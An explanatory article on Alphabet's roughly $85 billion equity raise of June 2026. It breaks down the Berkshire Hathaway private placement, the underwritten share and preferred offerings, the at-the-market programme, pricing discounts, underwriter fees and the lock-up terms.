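# Alphabet's $85 billion equity raise of June 2026: terms, buyers, dilution and share price

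## Why Alphabet sold shares and what the $85 billion counts

Alphabet Inc. is the American holding company that owns Google. In a press release on June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling new equity, meaning new ownership stakes in the company, largely to pay for data centres, servers and chips for artificial intelligence. The figure rose to $84.75 billion the next day and to about $90 billion by the end of that week. Press reports mostly used the second figure, rounded to $85 billion.

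Each figure combines four separate sales. Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment conglomerate, agreed to buy $10 billion of shares directly from Alphabet. Banks sold ordinary shares to the public and, in a separate offering, preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares in 2029. The fourth and largest, at $40 billion, was an arrangement that allowed Alphabet to sell more shares gradually at a later date if it chose to. By the end of June, Alphabet had collected about $49.6 billion from the first three sales and nothing from the fourth.

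### The three classes of share

Alphabet has three classes of ordinary share. Class A shares carry one vote each and trade on the Nasdaq exchange as GOOGL. Class C shares carry no votes and trade there as GOOG. Class B shares carry ten votes each and do not trade on any exchange. The classes are otherwise identical, including in their claims on dividends and on the company's assets in a liquidation, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to US regulators for the quarter to June 30.

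Control of the company therefore depends on Class B. In mid-July 2026 the 835 million Class B shares made up less than 7% of Alphabet's shares but, at ten votes each, carried about 59% of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of them. At those share counts, the two would need about 85% of Class B to outvote all other shareholders combined, and in recent years they have held close to that percentage.

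The June raise did not meaningfully weaken the founders' control of Alphabet. The company sold no Class B shares. It split both the Berkshire purchase and the public sale of ordinary shares evenly between Class A and Class C, so about half of the ordinary shares it issued carry no votes. Class B shares held 58.7% of the votes in July, down from 59.0% at the end of 2025, and part of that drop had causes other than the June sales.

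### What the company needed money for

Alphabet said it was raising the money for capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets. For Alphabet, that now means mostly servers, network equipment and the buildings that house them. In a presentation to investors that week, Alphabet (2026) reported capital expenditure of about $31 billion in 2022 and about $91 billion in 2025. It forecast $180 billion to $190 billion for 2026, about double the 2025 figure and six times the 2022 figure.

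Alphabet had already raised that forecast once before the sale and has raised it again since. *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (IEEE ComSoc, 2026) reported the first range, $175–185 billion, which Alphabet gave with its results for the last quarter of 2025, when analysts were expecting less than $120 billion. Alphabet raised the range to $180–190 billion on its first-quarter earnings call, and buyers had this guidance in June. About seven weeks after the sale, Alphabet raised it again to $195–205 billion, an increase that Kataria (2026) covered in *Alphabet postQ*, a research note for S&P Global.

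Alphabet confirmed its full-year spending forecast in October. It had spent $132 billion in nine months, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In June, the company had told investors only to expect a significant increase in 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives $300 billion for that year but gives no source for the figure. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, promised more detail with the fourth-quarter results, so it is safer to treat the $300 billion as an outside estimate than as company guidance.

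Management said it needed to spend on this scale because customers wanted more computing than Alphabet could supply. Google Cloud's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 63% higher than a year earlier. Its backlog, the value of signed contracts that Alphabet has not yet fulfilled, had nearly doubled in three months to more than $460 billion, and Alphabet expected to book about half of that as revenue within two years. These figures come from Alphabet, which chose them for people it hoped would buy shares, but demand has held up so far. Google Cloud's revenue rose from $20 billion in the first quarter to $30.7 billion in the third.

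Alphabet's operating cash flow was $174 billion in the 12 months to March 31, 2026. Operating cash flow is what is left from customers' payments after the company has paid its running costs and taxes, but before capital expenditure. If it stayed at that level, the spending in the June guidance would exceed it by $6 billion to $16 billion, and the spending in the July guidance would exceed it by $21 billion to $31 billion.

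Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus purchases of property and equipment, is the usual measure of whether a company pays for its own investment. Alphabet's was about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then fell to minus $5.9 billion in the second and minus $9.1 billion in the third.

In the third quarter, capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier, to $51.4 billion. Operating cash flow fell 13% to $42.3 billion, even though operating income rose 30%. Rijo attributes the gap between income and cash flow mainly to working capital. Items such as unpaid customer bills, inventory and tax payments took $17.4 billion out of the quarter's cash, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Some of that outflow may reverse. Cash from operations still covered 82% of the quarter's capital expenditure, and over the first nine months of 2026 the two differed by only $4.8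 billion. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, therefore overstated the change when he wrote that Alphabet was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

So the shortfall in free cash flow was, by itself, much too small to explain a sale on this scale. Capital expenditure was far from the only claim on Alphabet's cash, though. In the first half of 2026, when free cash flow came to $4.3 billion in total, the company also spent:

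| Other uses of cash, January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Acquisitions, chiefly the security company Wiz | $33.7 billion |
| Stakes in companies whose shares do not trade publicly | $22.1 billion |
| Payments connected with employees' share awards | $12.1 billion |
| Dividends | $5.2 billion |

That is about $73 billion, nearly all of which had to come from savings, new debt or new shares. The June announcement emphasises AI infrastructure and leaves this out. Money in the company's accounts is interchangeable, so each dollar from the share sale that went into a data centre freed another dollar for something else.

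### Why shares as well as debt

Alphabet could have tried to borrow the whole amount, but it had already borrowed a great deal. It said it had issued more than $85 billion of debt in six currencies over the previous year. *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), by the company's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, gives what appears to be the same total for a year and a half. Long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, and the company's notes include one due in 2126.

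Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Ashkenazi both told investors that Alphabet was adding equity so it could fund the investment "in a balanced way", from operating cash flow, debt and shares, and keep one of the strongest balance sheets in the world. Ashkenazi called the sale a "strategic proactive move to optimize our financial flexibility". A company has to repay debt with interest on a fixed date, whether or not its data centres make money, but it never has to repay ordinary shares, so selling shares now leaves it more room to borrow later.

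Alphabet's explanation is reasonable as an account of prudence, but it is not evidence that the company was short of money or that lenders were turning it away. At the end of March, Alphabet held $127 billion of cash and marketable securities against $81 billion of debt. Its interest expense in the second quarter was $1.3 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier but only about 3% of operating income. Neither Pichai nor Ashkenazi named a debt limit, so an outsider cannot check how much equity "balance" required.

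Alphabet's future commitments probably weighed more in the decision. At June 30, it had purchase commitments and other contractual obligations of $811 billion, mostly for technical infrastructure and inventory, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. It had signed a further $85.2 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. It had also backed other companies' obligations through guarantees and similar contracts, which could cost it up to $51.4 billion if those companies defaulted. Few of these commitments count as debt on the balance sheet, but they are somewhat like debt because Alphabet must pay, or may have to pay, however much AI earns. This suggests that Alphabet sold shares in June more to prepare for higher spending in 2027 than to cover a shortfall in 2026.

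The share sale also reversed Alphabet's practice of returning cash to shareholders by buying back its own shares, which reduces the number in existence. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It suspended them before the raise and bought none in the first half of 2026, although it still had its board's permission to repurchase another $69.5 billion.

### From $80 billion to $90 billion

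The whole process took five days. Alphabet announced the plan on Monday, June 1. By then it had agreed to the private sale with Berkshire and signed the contract for gradual sales with Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley. It still had to find buyers and set prices for the two public offerings.

Both were underwritten offerings, in which banks buy the securities from the company at a set price and resell them to investors. Investors asked for more than was available, and when Alphabet priced the offerings on June 2, it raised the sale of ordinary shares from $15 billion to $18 billion and the sale of preferred stock from $15 billion to $16.75 billion (Alphabet, 2026). These increases brought the total from $80 billion to $84.75 billion.

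In each public offering, Alphabet gave the banks an over-allotment option, which is a right to buy a further fixed amount at the offering price, less their usual discount. The banks had 30 days to use it for the ordinary shares and 13 days for the preferred stock. Such options exist because underwriters commonly sell more securities than the basic offering contains, often about 15% more, and must then obtain the extra ones to deliver. If the market price has risen above the offering price, it is cheaper for them to use the option and take new securities from the company. If the price has fallen, they can buy in the market instead, which gives the price some support. Because the banks decide whether to use the option, a company cannot know on pricing day exactly how much it will raise.

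The banks had used both options in full by June 4, when Cleary Gottlieb reported it. The options added $2.7 billion of ordinary shares and $2.5 billion of preferred stock, bringing the total to $89.95 billion.

The public sale of ordinary shares and the Berkshire purchase closed on Thursday, June 4, when buyers paid and received their securities. The preferred stock sale closed on Friday, June 5.

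| Sale | What it is | Announced June 1 | Priced June 2 | With options exercised | Net cash received by June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private placement | New Class A and Class C shares sold to one chosen buyer, Berkshire Hathaway, without a public offering | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Underwritten share offering | New Class A and Class C shares sold to the public through banks | $15 billion | $18 billion | $20.7 billion | $20.5 billion |
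| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | Stock that pays a fixed dividend and must turn into ordinary shares in May 2029 | $15 billion | $16.75 billion | $19.25 billion | $19.1 billion |
| At-the-market (ATM) programme | A standing arrangement to sell new shares gradually at market prices | Up to $40 billion | Up to $40 billion | Up to $40 billion | Nothing |
| Total | | $80 billion | $84.75 billion | $89.95 billion | $49.6 billion |

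### The headline and the cash

The last two columns of the table differ for two reasons, one trivial and one large.

One minor difference is between gross and net proceeds. Gross proceeds are what buyers pay, and net proceeds are what the company keeps after the banks' discount and costs such as legal fees. Buyers paid $19.25 billion for the preferred stock and Alphabet received $19.06 billion, so the costs were about 1%. Alphabet then spent $1.0 billion of its proceeds on a capped call, an option contract with banks that offsets part of the dilution when the preferred stock converts. That left about $48.6 billion from the June sales for Alphabet to spend.

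The $40 billion for the ATM programme was a ceiling. The agreement allowed Alphabet to sell up to that much stock, at times and in amounts of its choosing, with no obligation to sell any. Alphabet had said from the start that it did not expect to begin before the third quarter, and by June 30 it had sold no shares under the programme. The pricing release accurately describes the programme's contribution to the $84.75 billion total as "potential gross proceeds". Press reports were often less precise. In late October, Gerut still described Alphabet as having raised $84.8 billion in June. That figure wrongly includes the $40 billion that Alphabet had not raised and omits the $5.2 billion that it had raised through the over-allotment options.

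Another reason to keep the $40 billion separate is that Alphabet meant most of it to cover the tax due on employees' share awards. Even if the company sells every share the programme allows, the link to AI capacity is indirect. Alphabet tied the $50 billion from the other three sales to AI spending, though the formal wording was "general corporate purposes, including" such spending.

Rijo reports that Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, along with $28.7 billion of notes. It probably sold those shares through the ATM programme, given the programme's planned start date. The $12.4 billion brings the cash from new equity to about $62 billion by the end of September, well short of either headline figure.

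### Whether it was the largest ever

Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, called the raise the largest equity offering in history, breaking the record Petrobras set in 2010. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, sold about $70 billion of shares that September.

Petrobras keeps the record, with $70 billion against Alphabet's $50 billion, if the unused ATM programme is left out. Alphabet's headline figure of $85 billion or $90 billion is higher, but nearly half of it was that programme, and nobody would normally count shares that a company has not sold.

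Petrobras raised less than $30 billion in cash, because the Brazilian government took some $42 billion of the shares in exchange for rights to about five billion barrels of oil. Alphabet raised more cash than that, at $50 billion. It also raised more than Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which took in $29.4 billion, including the over-allotment option, when it first listed its shares in 2019. The comparison is open to objection because Alphabet's $50 billion combines three sales, one of them to a single buyer, and two kinds of security. Its public sale of ordinary shares raised $20.7 billion, less than Aramco's.

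It is fairest to say that in June 2026 Alphabet collected more cash from new equity in one week than Petrobras or Aramco did in their record sales. Dina was writing on June 3, so the comparison excludes later sales. A company that has since raised more than $50 billion in cash in a single share sale would have a stronger claim to the record.

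## Berkshire Hathaway's $10 billion private purchase

The sale to Berkshire was the smallest of the four. On June 1, a Berkshire affiliate agreed to buy 14,212,035 Class A shares at about $351.81 each and 14,359,656 Class C shares at about $348.20 each. Goldman Sachs was the placement agent, arranging the sale for Alphabet without buying the shares itself.

Berkshire bought ordinary shares, which carry the same dividends and votes as any other holder's. According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the sales document for the public offering of ordinary shares, Berkshire also received "certain registration rights", which concern how it can resell its shares.

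### Why the shares were unregistered

A company that offers securities to the American public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish a prospectus. Alphabet did not register Berkshire's shares because section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933 exempts sales that involve no public offering. The rationale is that a large professional buyer can ask its own questions and does not need a prospectus.

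Because the shares are unregistered, Berkshire may not resell them in the United States unless Alphabet registers them or an exemption applies. Registration rights generally let a holder require the company to file the documents for a public resale. Under the SEC's Rule 144, an investor without control over the company can usually start reselling such shares after six months, a period that ended in early December 2026.

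Alphabet, its directors and its executive officers also promised the underwriters not to sell shares for up to 60 days without Goldman's consent (a lock-up). Alphabet disclosed no such promise by Berkshire, and Alphabet's own lock-up allowed the company to register Berkshire's shares for resale during that period. The restrictions on Berkshire therefore look light, especially for an investor that often holds shares for decades.

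### Whether Berkshire got a bargain

Berkshire's chief executive, Greg Abel, said in a CNBC (2026) interview on September 2 that he had recommended a 6.5% discount. He did not say which price he measured it from, but the June 1 close fits. Traders Union's *Alphabet declines amid $80 billion share issuance and AI investments* (2026) gives that close as $372.60, apparently for Class C, and Berkshire's Class C price was 6.5% lower.

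| Price per share | Class A | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Close on June 1 | About $376, if the discount was also 6.5% | $372.60 |
| Close on June 2 | $361.85 | $358.39 |
| Public offering price, set June 2 | $355.20 | $351.80 |
| Berkshire's price, announced June 1 | $351.81 | $348.20 |
| What Alphabet kept from the public price after the banks' discount | $351.74 | $348.38 |

At the June 1 close, Berkshire's new shares were worth about $10.7 billion, or $700 million more than it paid. The $700 million overstates the bargain, because Alphabet could not have sold tens of billions of dollars of new stock at that price. The shares fell almost 4% on June 2, and the public then bought at a further 1.8% discount. Public buyers of Class C shares therefore paid 5.6% less than the June 1 close, which is most of the discount Berkshire negotiated.

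Berkshire paid about 1% less than the public did, saving roughly $100 million on its $10 billion purchase. This discount made little difference to Alphabet's proceeds, because the underwriters took about 1% of the price of the shares sold to the public. After that deduction, Alphabet kept $351.7409 for each Class A share and $348.3775 for each Class C share. Berkshire paid 7 cents more than this for Class A and 18 cents less for Class C. In total, Alphabet received about $1.6 million less from Berkshire than it would have kept by selling the same shares through the underwriters, before any fee to Goldman for the placement.

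This comparison depends on how the shares moved after Berkshire's price was fixed, though. If Alphabet's shares had stayed at their June 1 level and the public offering had still been priced 1.8% below the market, Berkshire would have paid almost 5% less than the public, an advantage of about $500 million. If the shares had fallen a few per cent more than they did, Berkshire would have paid more than the public. It took that risk for a day, and the result was close to neutral.

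The near match with Alphabet's net price is also weaker evidence of a fair deal than it seems, because the Berkshire deal may have influenced the public price. Alphabet published Berkshire's price on June 1, so public investors knew it when they placed their orders and had a reason to resist paying much more. Still, Berkshire paid only slightly less than other buyers, and its discount was large only relative to a market price that did not last.

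### The contrast with Goldman Sachs in 2008

Semafor called the purchase unusual for Berkshire, which has historically reserved its largest investments for takeovers and lucrative rescues of troubled companies. The best-known rescue was of Goldman Sachs in September 2008, about a week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Berkshire agreed to invest $5 billion on much better terms than it got from Alphabet.

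Berkshire bought preferred stock from Goldman that paid a fixed dividend of 10%, or $500 million a year. Preferred stock ranks ahead of ordinary shares for dividends and in a liquidation. Goldman could buy the stock back at any time for 10% more than Berkshire had paid. Berkshire also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy another $5 billion of ordinary shares at $115 each at any time in the next five years. Goldman's shares were then trading at about $125, so the warrants were valuable from the first day. Goldman bought back the preferred stock in 2011 for $5.5 billion. In 2013 it settled the warrants by giving Berkshire about 13 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion, at no further charge.

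Berkshire has none of these protections at Alphabet. At the recent dividend rate, its $10 billion of new shares pay about $25 million a year, or 0.25%. Alphabet has no obligation to buy the shares back, and Berkshire received no warrants, so nearly all of Berkshire's return depends on the share price.

Alphabet was selling preferred stock with a 6.25% dividend to the public in the same week, but Berkshire's purchase included none of it. One sentence in Alphabet's June 1 announcement describes interests in preferred stock as part of the private placement. That wording may be left over from an earlier plan or may be a drafting mistake.

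The difference in terms mostly reflects how badly each company needed the money. Goldman was raising capital in a panic, when other investors doubted that large investment banks would survive, and Berkshire's investment equaled roughly a tenth of Goldman's market value. Alphabet had more cash and securities than debt, and $10 billion was about 0.2% of its market value, so it had no reason to offer Berkshire the terms of a rescue.

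### How Berkshire's stake grew

Berkshire already owned Alphabet shares. Large investment managers in the United States must report their holdings of American-listed shares each quarter on Form 13F, and Berkshire's reports show three large steps in its Alphabet holding.

| Date | Alphabet shares held | Value on that date | Share of all Alphabet stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 17.8 million | $4.3 billion | 0.15% |
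| March 31, 2026 | 57.8 million | $16.6 billion | 0.5% |
| June 30, 2026 | Nearly 106 million | $37.8 billion | 0.9% |

Bloomberg's *Buffett's Berkshire Builds a $4.9 Billion Stake in Alphabet* (2025) put Berkshire's first Alphabet holding at 0.31% of the outstanding shares. That is its percentage of the Class A shares alone, and its percentage of all three classes combined is half that. Webull reported that the holding did not change in the last quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Berkshire tripled its Class A holding to 54.2 million shares and bought its first Class C shares, worth about $1 billion at the end of March (Webull's *Warren Buffett Takes Credit for Berkshire's Alphabet Stock Buy*).

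The private purchase accounts for only part of the second-quarter increase in Berkshire's Alphabet holding. Stempel (2026), in *Alphabet becomes Berkshire Hathaway's third-largest investment*, reported that the holding grew by 83% that quarter, leaving it behind only Apple and American Express among Berkshire's stocks. Berkshire added about 48 million shares, of which Alphabet sold it 28.6 million. It must have bought the other 19 or 20 million, worth about $7 billion at the end of June, in the market. The Motley Fool's *Berkshire Hathaway Has 10% of Its $358 Billion Portfolio Invested* also attributes the increase to both the private purchase and market purchases.

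Berkshire was therefore buying Alphabet shares at market prices before the private deal and in the same quarter as the deal, so the discount is unlikely to have been its main reason for investing. The stake gives Berkshire little influence. It owns 0.9% of the company but has only about 0.5% or 0.6% of the votes because of the founders' Class B shares.

### Who decided, and why

When Berkshire first disclosed the investment, outsiders could not tell who had made it. The Star's *Berkshire reveals new $4.3 billion Alphabet stake, sells more Apple* (2025) listed four candidates: Warren Buffett, then still chief executive; the portfolio managers Todd Combs and Ted Weschler; and Abel, who was due to succeed Buffett. Many observers later took the growing stake as a sign of Abel's influence, because he became chief executive at the start of 2026 and Buffett had long avoided most technology companies.

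Buffett corrected them in a CNBC (2026) interview on July 15. "I initiated it," he said of the investment, though he called Abel "the decider" and said neither man did anything the other disapproved of. Buffett remains Berkshire's chairman, and the two talk almost every day.

Abel gave the fuller account of the June purchase in his September interview. On a Sunday morning in late May, he received a call asking whether Berkshire wanted to take part in Alphabet's coming share sale, with no amount or terms set. Abel then called Buffett, and they discussed buying $10 billion or more and the size of the discount. They agreed on 6.5%, and Berkshire took those terms to Alphabet. The last two Sundays in May fell on the 24th and the 31st, so the parties settled the deal in little more than a week at most, and possibly in a day. By his account, Berkshire proposed the discount, and Reuters also reported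 that Abel took credit for it.

Neither man explained in detail why Alphabet was worth the price. Abel told CNBC that Berkshire's own businesses had shown him how companies were using AI and what they gained from it, and that he saw Google as "a significant player". He declined to give specifics, as Berkshire usually does when discussing its shareholdings.

Buffett was less enthusiastic. He told CNBC that he liked at least four or five of Berkshire's other businesses better. He thought Google more likely to be a winner than 90% or 95% of what Wall Street sells, and admitted he had been wrong not to buy it when it needed much less capital. But he said Google and its competitors were now spending hundreds of billions of dollars and had no choice. Buffett considers a business good if it earns far more on its capital than government bonds pay. He did not say whether he expected Alphabet's data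 centres to meet that test.

Berkshire also has a commercial interest in data centre construction. Its energy division supplies electricity to several data centres in Iowa, where Abel said they made up about 8% of its load last year, and he expects more demand. That interest is small next to Berkshire's $37.8 billion shareholding, but it means the company was not entirely impartial about AI spending.

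### Whether Berkshire's name mattered

Semafor wrote that Berkshire's money would "anchor" the share sale. An anchor investor is a large, well-known buyer whose early commitment encourages others to follow. Investors tend to be suspicious when a company sells new shares, because its managers know more about the business than they do and would rather sell when the price is high. A buyer known for refusing to overpay may ease that suspicion, particularly if it puts in $10 billion before the public offering has a price.

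Alphabet evidently thought Berkshire's name was worth advertising, since it put the agreement directly under the headline of its June 1 announcement and did so again when it priced the public offerings the next day.

The $10 billion mattered much less. It was about a fifth of what Alphabet collected in June, but only three weeks of its operating cash flow and about 5% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The banks bought another $5.2 billion of securities through their over-allotment options alone, so Alphabet could probably have raised most or all of Berkshire's $10 billion from the public. Berkshire also guaranteed nothing to other investors. Each sale could close without the others, and Berkshire had no duty to buy more if public demand was weak.

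The effect of Berkshire's name is much harder to judge. Alphabet enlarged the public offerings, which may mean that Berkshire's involvement reassured investors, or only that they liked Alphabet at a price well below the previous day's. The shares fell on June 2, so Berkshire's involvement did not cancel out the bad news of a large share sale, though they might have fallen further without it. Publishing the 6.5% discount may even have encouraged other buyers to hold out for a similar one.

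Berkshire's name probably helped the sale a little, but it would probably have succeeded without Berkshire. Alphabet did not need a large effect to justify the deal, because it received almost as much per share from Berkshire as it netted from selling to the public.

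## The public sale of Class A and Class C shares

Alphabet's public sale of ordinary shares took three days from launch to payment. In that time it grew from $15 billion to $18 billion, and then to $20.7 billion with the over-allotment options. A first listing usually takes months, but a listed company can sell shares faster because it already publishes audited accounts and its shares have a market price.

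### How the sale worked

Alphabet used a shelf registration, a general filing with the SEC that lets a company sell securities later without a new review each time. The main document in that filing, the base prospectus, is dated June 1 and covers debt, shares, warrants and other securities, without amounts or prices. The filing takes effect immediately for a company as large and established as Alphabet, so it could register the shares and start selling them on the same day.

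For each sale, the company adds a prospectus supplement. The preliminary version describes the offer but leaves out the final price. Alphabet launched its offer after the stock market closed. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) is timestamped 5:13 p.m. in New York, just over an hour after the close. Investors therefore had the night to read the terms before regular trading resumed.

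The banks then build an order book, a list of how many shares each investor wants and at what price. Some investors name a maximum price, and others accept whatever price the company sets. The banks use the book to estimate how many shares they could sell at each price. Alphabet's banks had one night and one trading day to do this.

Alphabet and the lead banks settled the price and size on June 2, after seeing that day's closing prices. The banks then signed a contract that obliged them to buy the whole basic offering if they bought any of it. They also had to divide the shares among the investors who had ordered them. Lead banks usually consult the company about this and favour investors they expect to hold the shares. They do not have to treat orders equally, and Alphabet's underwriters kept the right to reject any order in whole or in part.

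Alphabet dated its pricing announcement June 2 but issued it on June 3, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Buyers received their shares two days after pricing. U.S. share trades normally settle after one business day, but the rules allow two for offerings that banks price in the late afternoon or evening.

The speed of the offering mainly protects the seller. Once traders know that a large block of shares is coming, they have a reason to sell first and buy back more cheaply in the offering. A quick offering gives them less time to do this. It also gives investors less time to study the company, but that matters little when the company is as closely followed as Alphabet.

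### The price and the discount

| | Class A | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the basic offering | 25,459,689 | 25,459,689 |
| Extra shares under the options | 3,818,953 | 3,818,953 |
| Market close on June 2 | $361.85 | $358.39 |
| Price to the public | $355.1982 | $351.8018 |
| Discount to the close | $6.65 (1.84%) | $6.59 (1.84%) |
| Amount raised, with options | $10.4 billion | $10.3 billion |

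The prices of one Class A share and one Class C share add up to exactly $707. The banks appear to have agreed on a round price for the pair and then divided it in proportion to the two closing prices. This gave buyers the same percentage discount on both classes.

Alphabet had to offer some discount because nobody could have sold $18 billion of its shares on the exchange in an evening at the closing price, and because buyers risked the price falling before they could resell. The 1.84% discount was modest, as a few per cent is common in large sales by listed companies. That figure excludes the fall of almost 4% during June 2, after Alphabet had announced the sale. Across all 58.6 million shares, the discount to the June 2 close cost existing shareholders about $388 million.

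When investors order more shares than a company is offering, the company can raise the price, sell more shares or do both. Alphabet increased the basic offering by a fifth, from $15 billion to $18 billion. It might have obtained a slightly higher price by keeping the original size, but it evidently preferred to raise more money.

The combined underwritten offering was the largest American follow-on (a share sale by an already listed company), according to the data firm LSEG. *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, by the underwriters' law firm Davis Polk, cites that ranking, which counts both the preferred stock and the ordinary shares, about $40 billion in all. The ordinary shares alone roughly matched the $20.7 billion of stock in the insurer AIG that the US Treasury sold in September 2012.

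### The banks and their fee

Underwriters earn their fee by buying shares from the company for less than they charge the public. Here the difference was $3.4573 for each Class A share and $3.4243 for each Class C share, or 0.97% of the public price. The total was $175.2 million on the basic offering and $201.5 million with the options. Alphabet expected to pay about $5 million in other expenses.

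Alphabet paid its banks $201.5 million, or about 1% of the sale, which is a low rate. Banks often charge 3% to 5% on ordinary follow-on sales, and perhaps 1% to 3% on sales of several billion dollars. The percentage falls with size because selling $20 billion of shares does not take ten times the work of selling $2 billion. Facebook's underwriters received 1.1% of its $16 billion initial public offering in 2012, or about $176 million, when most companies going public paid a much higher rate. At 2%, Alphabet's fee would have been $414 million.

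Alphabet paid the banks the same 0.97% on its preferred stock, or $0.4867 of each $50, according to the prospectus supplement for that sale (Alphabet, 2026). For sales under the ATM programme, it agreed to pay no more than 0.5%. The lower rate makes sense because banks that sell shares gradually at market prices do not have to commit to buying a large block at a fixed price.

Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley led a group of 31 underwriters. Each bank was responsible only for its own portion, which was the same percentage of both classes.

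| Underwriters | Portion of the basic offering, each | Approximate value, each | Portion for the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley | 15% | $2.7 billion | 45% |
| BofA, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC, Wells Fargo | 5% | $900 million | 25% |
| Barclays, BNP Paribas, BTIG, Crédit Agricole, Mizuho, RBC, Société Générale, TD | 2.75% | $495 million | 22% |
| Academy, BBVA, Commerzbank, ING, MUFG, Santander, Scotiabank | 1% | $180 million | 7% |
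| Bancroft, Blaylock Van, Cabrera, Guzman, Loop, Mischler, Siebert Williams Shank, Telsey | 0.125% | $22.5 million | 1% |

These portions show how much each bank promised to buy, not which bank's clients received the shares. Most of the firms in the last row belong to women, veterans or ethnic minorities, and large American companies often include such firms in their share and bond sales.

The banks signed the contract only after collecting orders, which reduced their risk but did not remove it. If buyers had refused to pay and the shares had fallen 5% below the offering price, each of the three lead banks would have lost about $135 million on its portion. Each lead bank's part of the fee on the basic offering was about $26 million, if the banks divided the fee in the same proportions as the shares. A loss of this kind was very unlikely over two days, so most of the fee was for finding buyers.

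### How the banks sold more than the basic offering

The options covered exactly 15% of the basic offering, the most that American rules allow. In its second public share sale, in September 2005, Google offered 14,159,265 shares at $295 each. The option in that sale was for only 600,000 more shares, or about 4%, according to *Google's winning streak woos investors* (2005).

Banks that sell more shares than the basic offering contains have a short position, meaning they owe investors shares they do not yet have. Alphabet's banks could cover a short position of up to 3,818,953 shares of each class entirely through the option.

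The option price for Class A shares was $351.74. If the banks used the option, they earned their normal $3.46 a share, or about $13 million on all the extra Class A shares. If the market price had fallen to $345, they could have bought the shares on the exchange instead and earned $10.20 each, or about $39 million. Banks can therefore profit from a fall in the price of shares they have just sold, but to do so they have to buy when other investors are selling, which can slow the fall.

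The banks could support the price in other ways as well:

- **Naked short sales:** The banks may sell even more shares than the option covers. They must buy the excess on the exchange whatever it costs, so they are more likely to do this when they expect the price to be weak after the sale.
- **Stabilising purchases:** The banks may bid for shares on the exchange before the offering is complete, to prevent or slow a decline. American rules do not let them make such bids above the offering price.
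- **Penalty bids:** If an underwriter's clients quickly resell their shares and the lead banks buy them back, the lead banks can make that underwriter return part of its fee. This gives each underwriter a reason to choose clients who will keep the shares.

Alphabet warned buyers that these activities could keep its share price higher than it would otherwise have been. The banks were not obliged to carry them out and could stop at any time.

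The banks had 30 days to use the options but used them in full within two days. This indicates that they had found buyers for all $20.7 billion of shares and that buying on the exchange would have cost them more than the option price. Trading on June 3 is consistent with this, as Parameter, a small financial news site, reported a low of $358.10 for Class A shares that day, above both the option price and the public price. Parameter's figures are only a rough guide, because its percentage change for the day does not quite match Alphabet's official June 2 close.

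Full exercise is limited evidence of enthusiasm, because the banks had reason to use the option as long as the market price was a little above $351.74. Class A shares had closed at $361.85 on the day of pricing. Google's first listing in 2004 was a much clearer success. Its underwriters bought 2.94 million extra shares at $85 as the market price reached $108.31, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google Sells Additional IPO Stock* (2004).

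The early exercise suggests that the banks were not very worried about a fall in the share price. By taking the extra shares from Alphabet straight away, they gave up the chance to cover that short position more cheaply if the price dropped, and so had one less reason to buy in the market if it did. They may still have made other purchases to support the price, but these would not have changed the number of shares Alphabet issued.

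### The lock-up

Alphabet, its directors and its executive officers agreed to a lock-up, because investors who buy a large block of new shares do not want the company or its managers to sell more a week later. The lock-up covered ordinary shares and securities that convert into them. It was set to end when Alphabet announced its second-quarter results or on August 1, 60 days after June 2, whichever came first. Alphabet reported its results in late July, so the lock-up lasted about seven weeks.

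Page and Brin, who are directors, had by far the most to sell. In April they held about 747 million Class B shares, or 89.4% of the class. Class B shares convert to Class A shares when sold. At the public offering price, the founders' holding was worth about $265 billion, almost 13 times the size of the offering.

Alphabet's lock-up still allowed it to issue shares to employees and complete the Berkshire and preferred stock sales. The company could file the documents for the ATM programme but could not sell shares under it until the lock-up ended. It could also issue up to 5% of its outstanding Class A or Class C shares for acquisitions and similar deals. Even if that limit applied to only one class, it allowed roughly $100 billion of new stock, far more than the offering itself.

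Directors and officers could make gifts and transfer shares to relatives or family trusts if the recipients accepted the same restrictions. They could also return shares to Alphabet to cover tax when their awards vested. Existing trading plans, in which an executive fixes the terms of future trades in advance, were the exception most likely to lead to sales. Sales under a plan could continue if the executive had set it up and disclosed it to Goldman before the underwriters signed their contract.

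The lock-up mainly prevented insiders from making new, unplanned sales and Alphabet from making another large cash sale. It gave buyers reasonable protection for a few weeks, but they knew from the start that up to $40 billion of gradual sales could begin soon after it ended.

### Who bought the shares

Alphabet has disclosed little about the buyers. In a note accompanying its investor presentation, it described the underwritten offering as "oversubscribed", meaning that investors had ordered more than it offered. It did not report orders for the ordinary shares and the preferred stock separately, and it gave no total, so the excess demand could have been small or large.

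Investors bought $20.7 billion of ordinary shares, so their orders at the final price came to at least 1.38 times the $15 billion that Alphabet first offered. Total orders may have been much larger.

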